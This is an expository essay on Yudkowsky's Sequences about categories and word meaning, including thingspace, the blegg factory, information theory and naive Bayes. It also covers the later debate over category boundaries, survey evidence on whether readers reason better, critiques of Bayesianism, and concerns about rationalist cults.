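In *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace*, Yudkowsky describes an imaginary space with one dimension for every property a thing can have, such as mass, volume or colour. A robin is a single point in this space. Other robins lie close to it, sparrows and pigeons a little further away, and penguins further still. On this view, the word "bird" points to a cluster, and a definition only has to lead the listener there. "Feathered flying things" does this well enough, although penguins don't fly. A cluster may have no property that all its members share and all outsiders lack. People cope with this easily, and call a man who has lost a finger a nine-fingered human. (Mathematics is exempt, because a triangle is whatever its definition says.)

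The psychologist Eleanor Rosch did much of the research behind this view in the 1970s. She found that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. They are quicker to confirm that a robin is a bird than that a penguin is. Typical members also support stronger inferences. According to *What is typical about the typicality effect in category-based induction?*, Osherson and colleagues asked people in 1990 which was the better reason to believe a fact about the blood of all birds, that it was true of robins or that it was true of penguins. Over 90% chose robins.

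In *Typicality and Asymmetrical Similarity*, Yudkowsky cites a study by Lance Rips, whose subjects thought a disease was more likely to spread from robins to ducks than from ducks to robins. Yudkowsky treats this as a bias, since the difference between a duck and a robin is the same in both directions. By Bayes' rule, their answer could be justified only if ducks catch more diseases in the first place, which would make the chance that ducks have a disease given that robins do higher than the reverse, but nothing suggests that the subjects were thinking of this.

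Typicality is weaker evidence against definitions than Yudkowsky implies. In 1983 Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, even though they know the exact definition of "odd number". Similarity doesn't fully explain how people categorize things either. Hampton, in *Similarity and Categorization*, argues that many everyday concepts are built around clusters of similar things, but he also describes a backlash from researchers who doubted that similarity was enough. Frank Keil, for instance, found that older children say a raccoon altered to look like a skunk is still a raccoon. Thingspace can account for this result by including ancestry and DNA among its dimensions, but then someone has to say how much each dimension counts.

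An early reader asked how to measure distance between things that differ in weight, energy use and genes. Yudkowsky replied that statisticians often rescale every dimension to have the same spread, a trick he called ad hoc but useful, and that some sorting methods don't need a distance measure. Even with rescaling, someone still has to choose which properties to include. Whales are close to fish in shape and habitat but close to cows in ancestry, so how to group them depends partly on what the person sorting them wants to know.

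### The sorting factory

*Disguised Queries* describes a factory where a new worker must put blue eggs, called bleggs, in one bin and red cubes, called rubes, in another. The worker soon notices that bleggs are also furred, flexible and opaque, while rubes are smooth, hard and slightly translucent. Then a purple egg comes down the belt. It isn't a blegg by definition, because it isn't blue. But it is furred, flexible and opaque, and Susan, the senior sorter, says without hesitation that it belongs in the blegg bin.

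The worker asks why anyone sorts these objects, and Susan eventually explains that bleggs contain vanadium ore and rubes contain palladium, both of which industry uses. But "blegg" does not just mean "object containing vanadium", because colour and fur also help predict whether an object glows in the dark. Nearly all bleggs glow and nearly all rubes do not. About 2% of ordinary-looking bleggs contain palladium, and these glow as often as the rest. If the factory's scanner finds one, it should go in the rube bin, because the factory wants the metal. But anyone guessing whether it will glow when the lights go out should treat it as a blegg.

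So "Is it a blegg?" can mean "Which bin does it go in?" or "Will it glow?", and here those questions have different answers. Yudkowsky thinks many public arguments also use one question to stand for another. People who dispute whether atheism is a religion may really want to know whether atheists reason as believers do, or are as likely to become violent, and they can't learn either from a dictionary.

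### Why the question seems to stay open

Once the worker knows the object's colour, shape, texture, glow and metal, no practical question remains, yet it still seems reasonable to ask whether it is *really* a blegg. Yudkowsky explains this with two diagrams from *Neural Categories*, each showing a simple network that predicts some of an object's properties from others.

In Network 1, each property has a node that connects directly to every other node. If blue things are often furred, the link between the "blue" and "furred" nodes grows stronger. When someone sees a furred, egg-shaped, reddish-purple object, activity passes back and forth between the nodes until the network settles on a prediction that the object will glow and contain vanadium. No node stands for "blegg". In Network 2, the property nodes connect only to a central node for the category. The observed properties activate the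 central node, which then activates the nodes for the unobserved ones.

Network 2 is faster than Network 1 and needs fewer connections. It needs five rather than ten for five properties, and 100 rather than 4,950 for 100 properties. Network 1 may also take a long time to settle, and it can count evidence twice, when a suspicion that the object glows strengthens a suspicion that it contains vanadium, which then strengthens the suspicion that it glows. But Network 1 can represent exceptions that Network 2 misses, such as red objects that never glow but are otherwise like bleggs.

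In Network 1, nothing remains undecided once the observer has checked every property, but in Network 2 the central node can still be on or off. Yudkowsky suggests that human brains are closer to Network 2, and that the undecided node feels from the inside like an unanswered question. Even when people know Pluto's orbit, size and shape, they feel that it either is or isn't a planet, and they experience this as a fact about Pluto rather than about their own brains.

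He says that neither network is biologically realistic, and he reports no experiment on the feeling itself. A later comment on *Neural Categories*, citing the brain researcher Jeff Hawkins, proposes that the cortex is more like a sparse Network 1 in which the word "blegg" is one node among many. The explanation would still hold, because it requires only that the brain represents the label separately from the properties, so that knowing all the properties can leave the label unsettled.

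The dispute over the falling tree fits this account. Air vibrations and the experience of hearing usually occur together, so people use the word "sound" for both. The two people arguing know that in an empty forest the vibrations occur without anyone hearing them, but they still feel that there must be an answer to whether the tree makes a sound.

Yudkowsky's remedy is to taboo the word, as in the party game where players must describe something without using its name. In the argument over whether a tree falling in an empty forest makes a sound, neither person may say "sound" or any synonym. One then says that the tree makes the air vibrate, and the other says that it causes no experience of hearing. Both statements are true, so the argument ends. If "vibrate" caused trouble, they could taboo that too and talk about changes in air pressure.

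Tabooing a word can also expose a disagreement that the word conceals. Two people may agree that Socrates is human while one expects hemlock to kill him and the other does not. In disputes about free will, Yudkowsky advises both sides to avoid "choose", "decide" and "responsible" as well, and to describe what they think happens when a person acts. This is harder than giving a definition, because a definition often replaces one disputed word with another. Tabooing helps less when a rule depends on the word. For example, a court can describe a tomato completely and still have to decide whether to tax it as a vegetable.

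### What makes a category worth naming

Every word costs something to say and remember, and information theory gives a way to work out when a category repays the cost. The entropy of a system measures how uncertain someone is about its state, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

*Entropy, and Short Codes* describes a system with four states, whose probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Equal-length binary codes would take two digits per message. Yudkowsky instead assigns the codes 1, 01, 001 and 000, which average 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 digits. This equals the system's entropy, and no unambiguous code can have a lower average. The last state can't use the shorter code 10, because 1001 could then mean either the fourth state followed by the second or the first followed by the third. Short codes are limited, so it is best to use them for common messages.

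Yudkowsky sees the same economy in ordinary language, where "chair" is shorter than both "recliner" and "furniture" and people use it more often. Research by Steven Piantadosi and colleagues, reported by MIT News, found that a word's length depends more on how predictable it is from the words around it than on how often people use it. One reader pointed out that average length isn't all that matters, since a warning about a tiger should be short even where tigers are rare.

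A name for a *combination* of properties saves effort only if the properties go together more often than chance would predict, or if the combination predicts something else. The measure of going together is mutual information:

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

Suppose half the objects in a factory are blue and half are red, and half are eggs and half are cubes. Colour and shape each have an entropy of one bit, so describing both would take two bits if they were unrelated. But suppose 49% of the objects are blue eggs, 49% are red cubes, and the other two combinations account for 1% each. The joint entropy is then −2 × 0.49 log₂ 0.49 − 2 × 0.01 log₂ 0.01, or about 1.14 bits, so colour and shape share about 0.86 bits of information.

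| How often colour and shape match the pattern | Joint entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 0 |
| 75% | 1.81 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 1.47 | 0.53 |
| 98% | 1.14 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Someone who says "blegg" or "rube", and notes the occasional red egg, can describe a long run of objects with a little over half the digits needed to list each one's color and shape. The saving falls quickly as exceptions multiply. When 75% of the objects fit the pattern, it is still obvious to anyone who counts, but naming it saves less than a tenth of the digits.

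In *Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace*, Yudkowsky's example of a useless word is "wiggin", meaning a person with green eyes and black hair. If these traits are unrelated and predict nothing else, he calls the word a lie, because defining a word implies that it will help the listener infer something. One reader objected that he was attracted to women with green eyes and black hair and wanted a word for them. Another replied that the combination then predicts his attraction. This reply answers the objection, but it means that a speaker's interests can make a category worth naming.

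The ideal category does more than collect related properties. As Yudkowsky explains in *Conditional Independence, and Naive Bayes* (2008), it makes them independent of one another once the category is known. Colour tells the worker about shape only because it suggests whether the object is a blegg. If the worker already knows that it is, colour adds nothing. In the 98% case, this would happen if each property separately fitted the object's hidden kind about 99% of the time. For a category C and observed properties x₁ to xₙ, the formula known as naive Bayes is then:

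P(C|x₁,…,xₙ) ∝ P(C) × P(x₁|C) × … × P(xₙ|C)

Each property multiplies the odds by its own likelihood ratio. Suppose half the objects are bleggs and half are rubes, and that being blue, egg-shaped, furred and luminous each occurs in 95% of bleggs and 5% of rubes. A red, furred egg has two properties that favour "blegg" by 19 to 1 and one that favours "rube" by the same ratio, so the odds on "blegg" are 19 to 1, a probability of 95%. The chance that it glows is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 90%. Network 2 makes the same calculation if its central node has an S-shaped response and its connection weights are the logarithms of these ratios.

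Naive Bayes is called "naive" because it assumes that traits are independent once the category is known, which is rarely quite true. Among humans, talking and walking remain related, since babies do neither. Putting babies in their own category removes much of this dependence. The assumption is close to true for cats and dogs because the two species don't interbreed, so an animal's DNA accounts for many of its visible traits at once.

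### Whether boundaries may serve kindness

Rationalists later disagreed about how far these ideas limit the choice of a definition. The disagreement arose over gender, particularly whether to classify transgender people by the gender they identify with.

Scott Alexander's *The Categories Were Made For Man, Not Man For The Categories* (2014) argues that whether whales have hair is a matter of fact, but whether they are fish is a choice about where to draw a boundary. In its opening story, a traveller tells King Solomon that whales are not fish. Solomon replies that his word *dag* means finned creatures that swim in the sea. He only wants to know which ministry should handle whale oil, and the ministry for *dag* has the ships. Alexander compares category boundaries to national borders, which can serve their purposes badly without being false. Turkey owns a small plot inside Syria because a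 revered ancestor's tomb stands there. Alexander, who had just admitted a suicidal transgender man to a psychiatric hospital, argued that if a country can accept an odd border to honour a tomb, people can accept an unusual member of the category "man" to save a life.

Zack M. Davis, a programmer and LessWrong writer, replied in "Where to Draw the Boundaries?" (2019). The essay discusses dolphins and fish and doesn't mention gender, but in a later *Containment Thread on the Motivation and Political Context* he says he wrote it as a covert answer to Alexander and Yudkowsky. Davis holds that a category is a tool for prediction, so moving its boundary to make someone happy resembles adopting a belief for the same reason. He thinks a statement such as "trans women are women" needs an empirical argument and can't be made true by definition.

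In *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* (2021), Davis quotes Alexander's view that reality only partly determines how to define words, and that people can settle the rest only by looking at consequences. Davis answers that a reader could get this view from Yudkowsky's series only by skipping the mathematics. He accepts that people's purposes determine which properties they want to predict. But he argues that some category boundaries then predict those properties better than others, and that anyone who prefers a worse boundary for its effect on people's beliefs is misleading someone.

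Mutual information alone doesn't capture his point about purposes. Learning whether a number from 1 to 10 is even gives one bit, and so does learning whether it is above 5. But if someone estimates the number by guessing the average of its group, the mean squared error is 8 in the first case and 2 in the second, compared with 8.25 with no information. "High" and "low" are therefore better categories for estimating the number, whatever anyone would like to be true, while "odd" and "even" are better for working out whether two children can share that many sweets equally.

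Alexander's border comparison is weakest where people use a word to infer things that the new boundary doesn't change. Suppose 980 of 1,000 labeled objects contain vanadium, and the factory extends the label to ten more that don't. The label's success rate falls only from 98% to 97%, but anyone who relies on it for those ten objects will be wrong about the metal every time. In December 2019, Alexander added a note accepting that definitions can have drawbacks of this sort, including confusion and openings for deceptive rhetoric. He had always treated boundaries as trade-offs, so the remaining disagreement is over whether comfort should count at all in drawing them.

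Davis's charge of deception holds only if somebody is misled. If the factory announces the new rule, a listener can allow for it, and the label becomes a little less informative without being dishonest. The ten objects might also belong with the others in every respect except the metal. And some categories are like borders. "Married" and "citizen" predict how people will be treated largely because institutions have agreed to treat them that way.

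Gender words support inferences about bodies, social roles and how a person wishes to be treated. A doctor choosing a screening test and a colleague choosing a form of address may need different answers about the same person, just as sorting objects in the factory example could depend on their metal or on whether they glow. Following the 2008 essays, each can taboo the word and ask the question that matters to them. The argument persists because one public word has to serve all these purposes, and the mathematics doesn't determine which should come first.

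Both sides can quote Yudkowsky. In 2008 he told readers who put dolphins on a list of fish to admit they had made a mistake. In November 2018 he argued on Twitter that asking for a different pronoun is not a lie, and that insisting on one meaning of an openly disputed word is not a defense of truth. Davis took this as a retreat from the essays, and in *A Hill of Validity in Defense of Meaning* (2023) he recounts his long effort to obtain a correction. In September 2020 Yudkowsky clarified that categories, including gender, can be drawn badly. His two positions are compatible, since a person can use a word that is a poor guide to the facts without asserting anything false.

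In 2021 Yudkowsky proposed that "he" should simply refer to people who have asked for "he", with a default for everyone else, so that nobody has to take a side on a disputed question to speak grammatically. Davis objected that English speakers already infer a person's sex from "he" and "she", and will not stop because someone announces a new definition.

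## How rationalists use and judge the essays now

Davis could hold Yudkowsky to what he wrote in 2008 because rationalists still treat those posts as a common inheritance. A series of editors gave the posts that status by cutting and rearranging a very long blog.

### From blog to canon

In March 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley nonprofit where Yudkowsky works, published the essays as an ebook. *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* contains 333 of them and five older pieces. Of the 333, 58 had never belonged to a named series. Rob Bensinger, the book's editor, describes it as an introduction to the ideas behind LessWrong, MIRI, CFAR and much of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Goodreads lists the Kindle edition at 2,101 pages. One reader wrote a summary, *Rationality: Abridged*, to give the community a shorter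 introduction and a common point of reference.

The first two of the book's six volumes, *Map and Territory* and *How to Actually Change Your Mind*, came out in print in December 2018. In *Announcing a new edition of "Rationality"* (2018), MIRI said it had put new readers ahead of fidelity to the blog. It had rewritten much of the opening series, added glossaries and written out important references that had been hidden behind links. It promised the other four volumes "over the coming months". MIRI's sales page for *Rationality* still carries that promise and lists only two printed volumes.

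In 2022, LessWrong's staff chose fifty essays as a shorter canon, "Highlights from the Sequences". They recommend it in their guide for new users. In 2024, a weekly reading group began discussing the essays at Lighthaven, a Berkeley conference centre run by the same organisation as LessWrong, and continued through 2025.

In the community's 2024 survey, 41% of the 270 people who answered the question had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, and another 14% had read about three quarters. About 5% had read the highlights instead, and just under 10% had read none of the essays. These figures probably overstate how many users have read the essays. Only 279 people took the survey, compared with 3,083 in 2016, and 27% of the 2024 respondents said LessWrong had featured one of their posts on its front page. The organiser, who writes as Screwtape, did not believe the same share of all users had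 had a post featured.

Many people discover LessWrong through writing other than the essays. The largest group, 22%, came from *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction about a scientifically minded wizard. Among those who had joined within the past year, slightly more came from Scott Alexander's blogs than from the fan fiction. The essays still supply some of the community's habits and phrases. Among respondents, 53% felt very comfortable with "noticing you are confused", a skill that Yudkowsky mentions throughout the Sequences, while only 14% felt the same about goal factoring, a multi-step technique that CFAR teaches. When Screwtape asked for favourite quotations, many people gave the Tarski formula about wanting to believe whatever is true.

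### What Yudkowsky thinks he got wrong

In his 2015 preface to *Rationality*, Yudkowsky ranks five large mistakes he made in the essays. The worst was failing to see that the hard part of learning to think rationally is working out how to practise it, not learning the theory. The second was using grand, abstract problems as examples when people need to practise on things close to home. Two others were writing too much about rational belief and too little about rational action, and organising the posts badly.

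His fifth mistake was to call ideas stupid. He always gave his arguments before doing so. In 2009 he thought some open contempt for homeopathy might be useful, because people may take courtesy as a sign that they can believe something without losing status. He still thinks the discourtesy helped some readers, but he now takes more seriously the danger of building communities where people routinely mock unpopular views.

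The five mistakes he lists all concern teaching, emphasis or tone. None is a retraction of an argument, although some of the psychology he relied on has fared badly since. The first is still a serious admission, because it means someone could understand every essay and reason no better than before.

### How much was new

Yudkowsky cites few sources and prefers to work out philosophy for himself. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, worried in *Eliezer's Sequences and Mainstream Academia* (2012) that readers would think the essays were more original, and LessWrong's views more eccentric, than they are, and he listed academic precedents. Any textbook on Bayesian probability covers the ideas in the essays on evidence, and standard works on cognitive bias cover those in the essays on Asch and positive bias. Yudkowsky himself had traced *The Simple Truth* to Tarski, who held that "snow is white"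 is true if and only if snow is white. He had traced *Making Beliefs Pay Rent* to the American philosopher Charles Peirce, who in 1878 advised clarifying an idea by asking what practical effects its object might have.

Muehlhauser does not list every precedent. In 2000, eight years before Yudkowsky wrote about thingspace, the Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors published a theory of concepts as regions in a geometric space. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed sellers who are not allowed to lie but can withhold information. If buyers know that a seller could prove how good his goods are, they will assume the worst about anything he leaves out, so every seller except the one with the worst goods does best to disclose everything. Grossman and Milgrom worked out both how a buyer should respond to a selective seller, which Yudkowsky also explains, and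 how the seller should respond to such a buyer.

Muehlhauser thought that most of the essays' content was probably original and that they often changed readers more than the academic literature did. One commenter, who ran a local meetup, found that newcomers became wary on hearing that the group took its ideas from a website. He still used LessWrong because no other single source had all its ideas, even if each could be found somewhere else. Another commenter objected that several of the works on Muehlhauser's list had appeared after the essays.

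A harsher critic, Thrasymachus, replied that citing respectable precedents did not rebut the charge of parochialism, because the problem was overconfidence. For example, LessWrong members called free will a solved problem after Yudkowsky argued that it was compatible with determinism. About 40% of philosophers do not hold that view, and Thrasymachus could find no discussion on the site of the usual objections to it. One defender said he would rather trust the majority of informed people who also had an IQ above 130 and agreed with him about Newcomb's problem, a disputed puzzle in decision theory. This supported the criticism, because he was choosing experts partly by whether they agreed with him.

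Private vocabulary also makes corrections harder to find. A reader who searches for "positive bias" will find Yudkowsky's essay on Wason's number task, but psychologists discuss Klayman and Ha's reinterpretation of that task as "positive test strategy". A computer scientist who reviewed a later set of LessWrong books listed unfamiliar terms, some of which he could not find explained anywhere online.

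The critics are largely right about the individual ideas. The combination is still unusual, since few textbooks go from Bayes' rule to witch trials and then to the meaning of "planet". But a synthesis needs references at least as much as original research does, because without them readers don't see the objections others have made to each idea.

### Whether Bayes is the right standard

Other critics object to the standard itself. David Chapman, a writer with a doctorate in artificial intelligence, has argued since 2013 that Bayes' rule applies only after someone has done most of the hard work, which is to list the hypotheses and work out the probability of the evidence under each one. In Yudkowsky's lottery, the player knows every possible combination in advance, but a doctor facing an unfamiliar illness may have no list of possible diagnoses, or the list may leave out the right one.

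Someone who follows Bayes' rule correctly can still become confident in a false hypothesis if he never considered the true one. Suppose a gambler thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 80% of the time, and considers no other possibility. In fact it lands heads 60% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds on the biased coin by 1.6, and each tail multiplies them by 0.4. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the gambler will put the odds at about 4,700 to 1 that the coin is fair, and further tosses will tend to make him surer. If he had given the 60% coin a prior probability of just 1%, it would have needed fewer than six bits of evidence to become as probable as the fair coin, and 600 heads in 1,000 tosses would have supplied about 29.

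The calculations also grow quickly. A complete set of beliefs about 100 yes-or-no questions needs a probability for every combination of answers, about 1.3 × 10³⁰ in all. Naive Bayes avoids this by assuming that most connections between the answers do not exist. Finally, standard probability theory assumes a reasoner sees every logical consequence of every hypothesis.

Defenders reply that Bayes' rule is an ideal to approximate. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff showed in the 1960s how to include every hypothesis a computer program can express, with more weight on shorter programs. Yudkowsky accepts that no computer could carry out the full calculation. His "Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking" (2018) distinguishes methods that people use from laws that describe what any good method must achieve. He has long compared probability theory to thermodynamics, which limits the efficiency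 of every engine but does not specify how to build one.

This defence succeeds for much of what the essays teach. The argument against the witch courts needs no numbers and only two hypotheses, guilty and not guilty, which together cover every case. Chapman's objection matters more when someone wants to know how strong the evidence is. To estimate how likely the woman would be to show fear if she were innocent, a judge has to think of other reasons she might be afraid, and Bayes' rule does not help him think of them.

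Some evidence suggests that good reasoners approximate Bayes' rule. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran large forecasting tournaments, found that his best forecasters rarely calculated with it but revised their estimates often and in small steps, roughly as the rule requires.

Researchers at MIRI have tried to remove the assumption of perfect logic. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published a method called logical induction, which gives probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. It works like a market in which the traders are computer programs, each following its own betting rule. A share in "the millionth digit of pi is 7" pays 1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price serves as the statement's probability. The method sets prices so that no reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits while risking only a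 limited amount. If a quick rule predicted the digits better than the prices did, a program could keep profiting from it, so the prices must eventually reflect that rule.

In "Toward a New Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation" (2018), Abram Demski, also of MIRI, used this work to rethink Yudkowsky's account of explanation. Logical induction gives a reason to value predictions made in advance, since a trader can profit only from bets placed before the answer is known. An ideal Bayesian has every theory in mind from the start, so it makes no difference whether a theory comes before or after the evidence, but real scientists don't start with every theory in mind. When Einstein's theory of gravity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit in 1915, astronomers had known about the oddity since 1859, but physicists had only just learned that the theory implied it.

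Logical induction can run on a computer, but far too slowly to be useful. It is still a less unrealistic ideal than Solomonoff induction. It does not address Chapman's main complaint, because it does not help a scientist think of a better hypothesis.

### Whether readers reason better

Screwtape has used the community surveys to look for signs that the essays work. One measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a person gives and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In the 2023 survey, 80 people answered half a dozen questions that could be scored this way, such as whether the Dow Jones index would be higher the following July. They averaged 0.213. The 35 who had read all or nearly all of the Sequences averaged 0.212, and the others averaged 0.214.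 In groups this small, chance would usually produce a larger gap. The best scorer had read less than a quarter of the Sequences, and the worst was one of the 35.

The 2024 survey tested for the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking two events are more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen. Screwtape split respondents by whether their birthdays fell on odd or even dates. One group gave separate probabilities for a prediction about Donald Trump's tariffs and a prediction about spending cuts by his Department of Government Efficiency. The other group gave one probability that both would come true. The cuts seemed less likely than the tariffs, so the average for both should not exceed the average for the cuts.

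| Respondents | Cuts alone | Tariffs and cuts together |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 23.1% (101 people) | 25.9% (121) |
| Read all or nearly all of the Sequences | 22.7% (45) | 19.1% (48) |
| Everyone else, by subtraction | 23.5% (56) | 30.4% (73) |
| More than five years in the community | 17.1% (38) | 22.2% (59) |
| Attend meetups regularly | 31.4% (15) | 20.1% (22) |

This is the best result for the essays, but there are several reasons for caution. Yudkowsky discusses the conjunction fallacy by name, so his readers may have recognised it. People who had spent more than five years in the community did no better than average. Across all respondents, the median answer to both questions was 20%, so the fallacy shows up only in the means. Screwtape deliberately included the split question in the survey but did not commit in advance to a particular analysis, and calls the whole exercise a fishing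 expedition.

A third test checked for inconsistent values. A person with inconsistent values can accept a series of trades that each seem fair and end up with less than they started with. Respondents said what they would pay for LessWrong, what they would pay for five extra IQ points, how many IQ points a year's use of AI chatbots was worth, and how LessWrong compared with the chatbots. The last three answers imply a second price for LessWrong. The two prices differed by a factor of 33 for the typical respondent, and by a factor of 38 among people who had read all or nearly all of the Sequences. Some of the inconsistency was reasonable, because a first IQ point may be worth more than a fifth, but the Sequences readers showed no sign of being more consistent.

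Self-selection would make even a clear difference hard to interpret, because people who choose to read 2,000 pages about reasoning may have been unusually careful thinkers already. The same problem affects the data on CFAR. In the 2024 survey, 7 of the 19 respondents who had attended its classes felt very comfortable with goal factoring, compared with 19 of the 169 who had not. CFAR also surveyed people before its 2014 and 2015 workshops and again about a year later, and it reported gains in well-being and in how effectively they worked. But it had no control group and relied mainly on self-reports. People often sign up for a workshop when things are going badly, so some would probably have improved anyway.

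Controlled experiments show that training can reduce some biases. Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported in 2015 that a single session with an educational computer game cut the biases they measured by about 32% immediately and by about 24% at least two months later. Instructional videos had a smaller effect. In 2019 Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge tested whether such training carried over to a different setting. They gave 290 business students a case modelled on the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster without telling them it was connected to the training. Students who had already been trained were 29% less likely to choose the inferior option that confirmed their first hypothesis.

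Tetlock's forecasting tournaments are the closest comparison to the essays. His team randomly assigned some forecasters to about an hour of training in probability and common biases. In each of four years, their forecasts were 6–11% more accurate than those of untrained forecasters. So people can learn some of this material, at least if they then practise on real questions and find out whether they were right. That fits Yudkowsky's view of his largest mistake, since most of his readers had no such practice. Nobody appears to have randomly assigned people to read the essays themselves.

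In *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census Request for Comments* (2025), Screwtape planned more tests of reasoning for the next survey. The final survey, which ran until January 2026, repeated the test of consistent values, using uniform wording. Respondents traded sports cars against holidays and human lives.

### Recent judgements

Newcomers still find the essays useful. In *Open Thread Winter 2025/26*, Santiago Cifuentes, a research fellow, says he discovered LessWrong in 2023 while looking for material on rationality and found the Sequences "quite revealing". One commenter, however, considers the essays on map and territory timeless but advises people to skip most of the rest, because Yudkowsky trusted social science too readily and assumed that other people's minds had the same quirks as his.

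The harshest recent criticism concerns the readers the essays attract. For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Ozy Brennan interviewed ten people connected with troubled groups on the edge of the rationalist community. One group, the Zizians, has been linked to six violent deaths. Another, Leverage Research, began with a theory of psychology and broke into factions that fought each other with occult rituals. Brennan, who is a rationalist, says the Sequences implicitly promise that anyone who learns the art of thinking better can solve all their problems and join a small elite that will shape humanity's future. MIRI makes part of this promise openly when it advertises the book, suggesting that humanity may be ready to create a "martial art of mind".

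Brennan says the promise is false and that a person could learn any mental trick rationalists have from an introductory statistics course and a good workbook on cognitive behavioural therapy. Several interviewees said the Sequences provide the raw material for a cult. Brennan does not accuse Yudkowsky of wanting one, and notes that he keeps his distance from community-building and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him. But some readers arrive hoping an authority will perfect their thinking and give them a part in saving the world. The promise appeals most to people in serious trouble, who are also the least able to leave a group that mistreats them.

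Believing the promise does not always end badly. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he moved into Benton House, an early shared home for rationalists, and he was convinced that the future depended on his getting out of bed to learn programming. He recovered and became a programmer. Brennan finds that groups like his usually had practical goals they could visibly fail to reach. The troubled groups spent many hours discussing psychology and their members' feelings, and nothing outside the group could show them they were wrong. Yudkowsky's essay on anticipated experience gives the same reason for distrusting beliefs that rule out no possible experience.

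Brennan also advises people to trust an argument less as it becomes longer and more abstract, especially if it concludes that hurting someone is acceptable. Probability theory supports this, since if an argument has ten independent steps and each is 90% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is 35%. The essays give similar warnings about groups and enthusiasm, but the members of these groups either had not absorbed the warnings or did not apply them to themselves.

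It is hard to say how much the essays are to blame. The beliefs Brennan considers most harmful, such as the Zizians' view that one should always escalate when threatened, do not come from the four series on belief, evidence and words. Brennan has argued elsewhere that people become rationalists because they distrust authority and like to work things out for themselves, not because they are especially good at thinking. If so, some of them might have joined strange groups even if they had never read Yudkowsky. One interviewee doubted that rationalists are any more dysfunctional than other people, and suggested that their failures make better stories. Ten interviews cannot settle that, and nobody has compared how often such groups form among rationalists and elsewhere.
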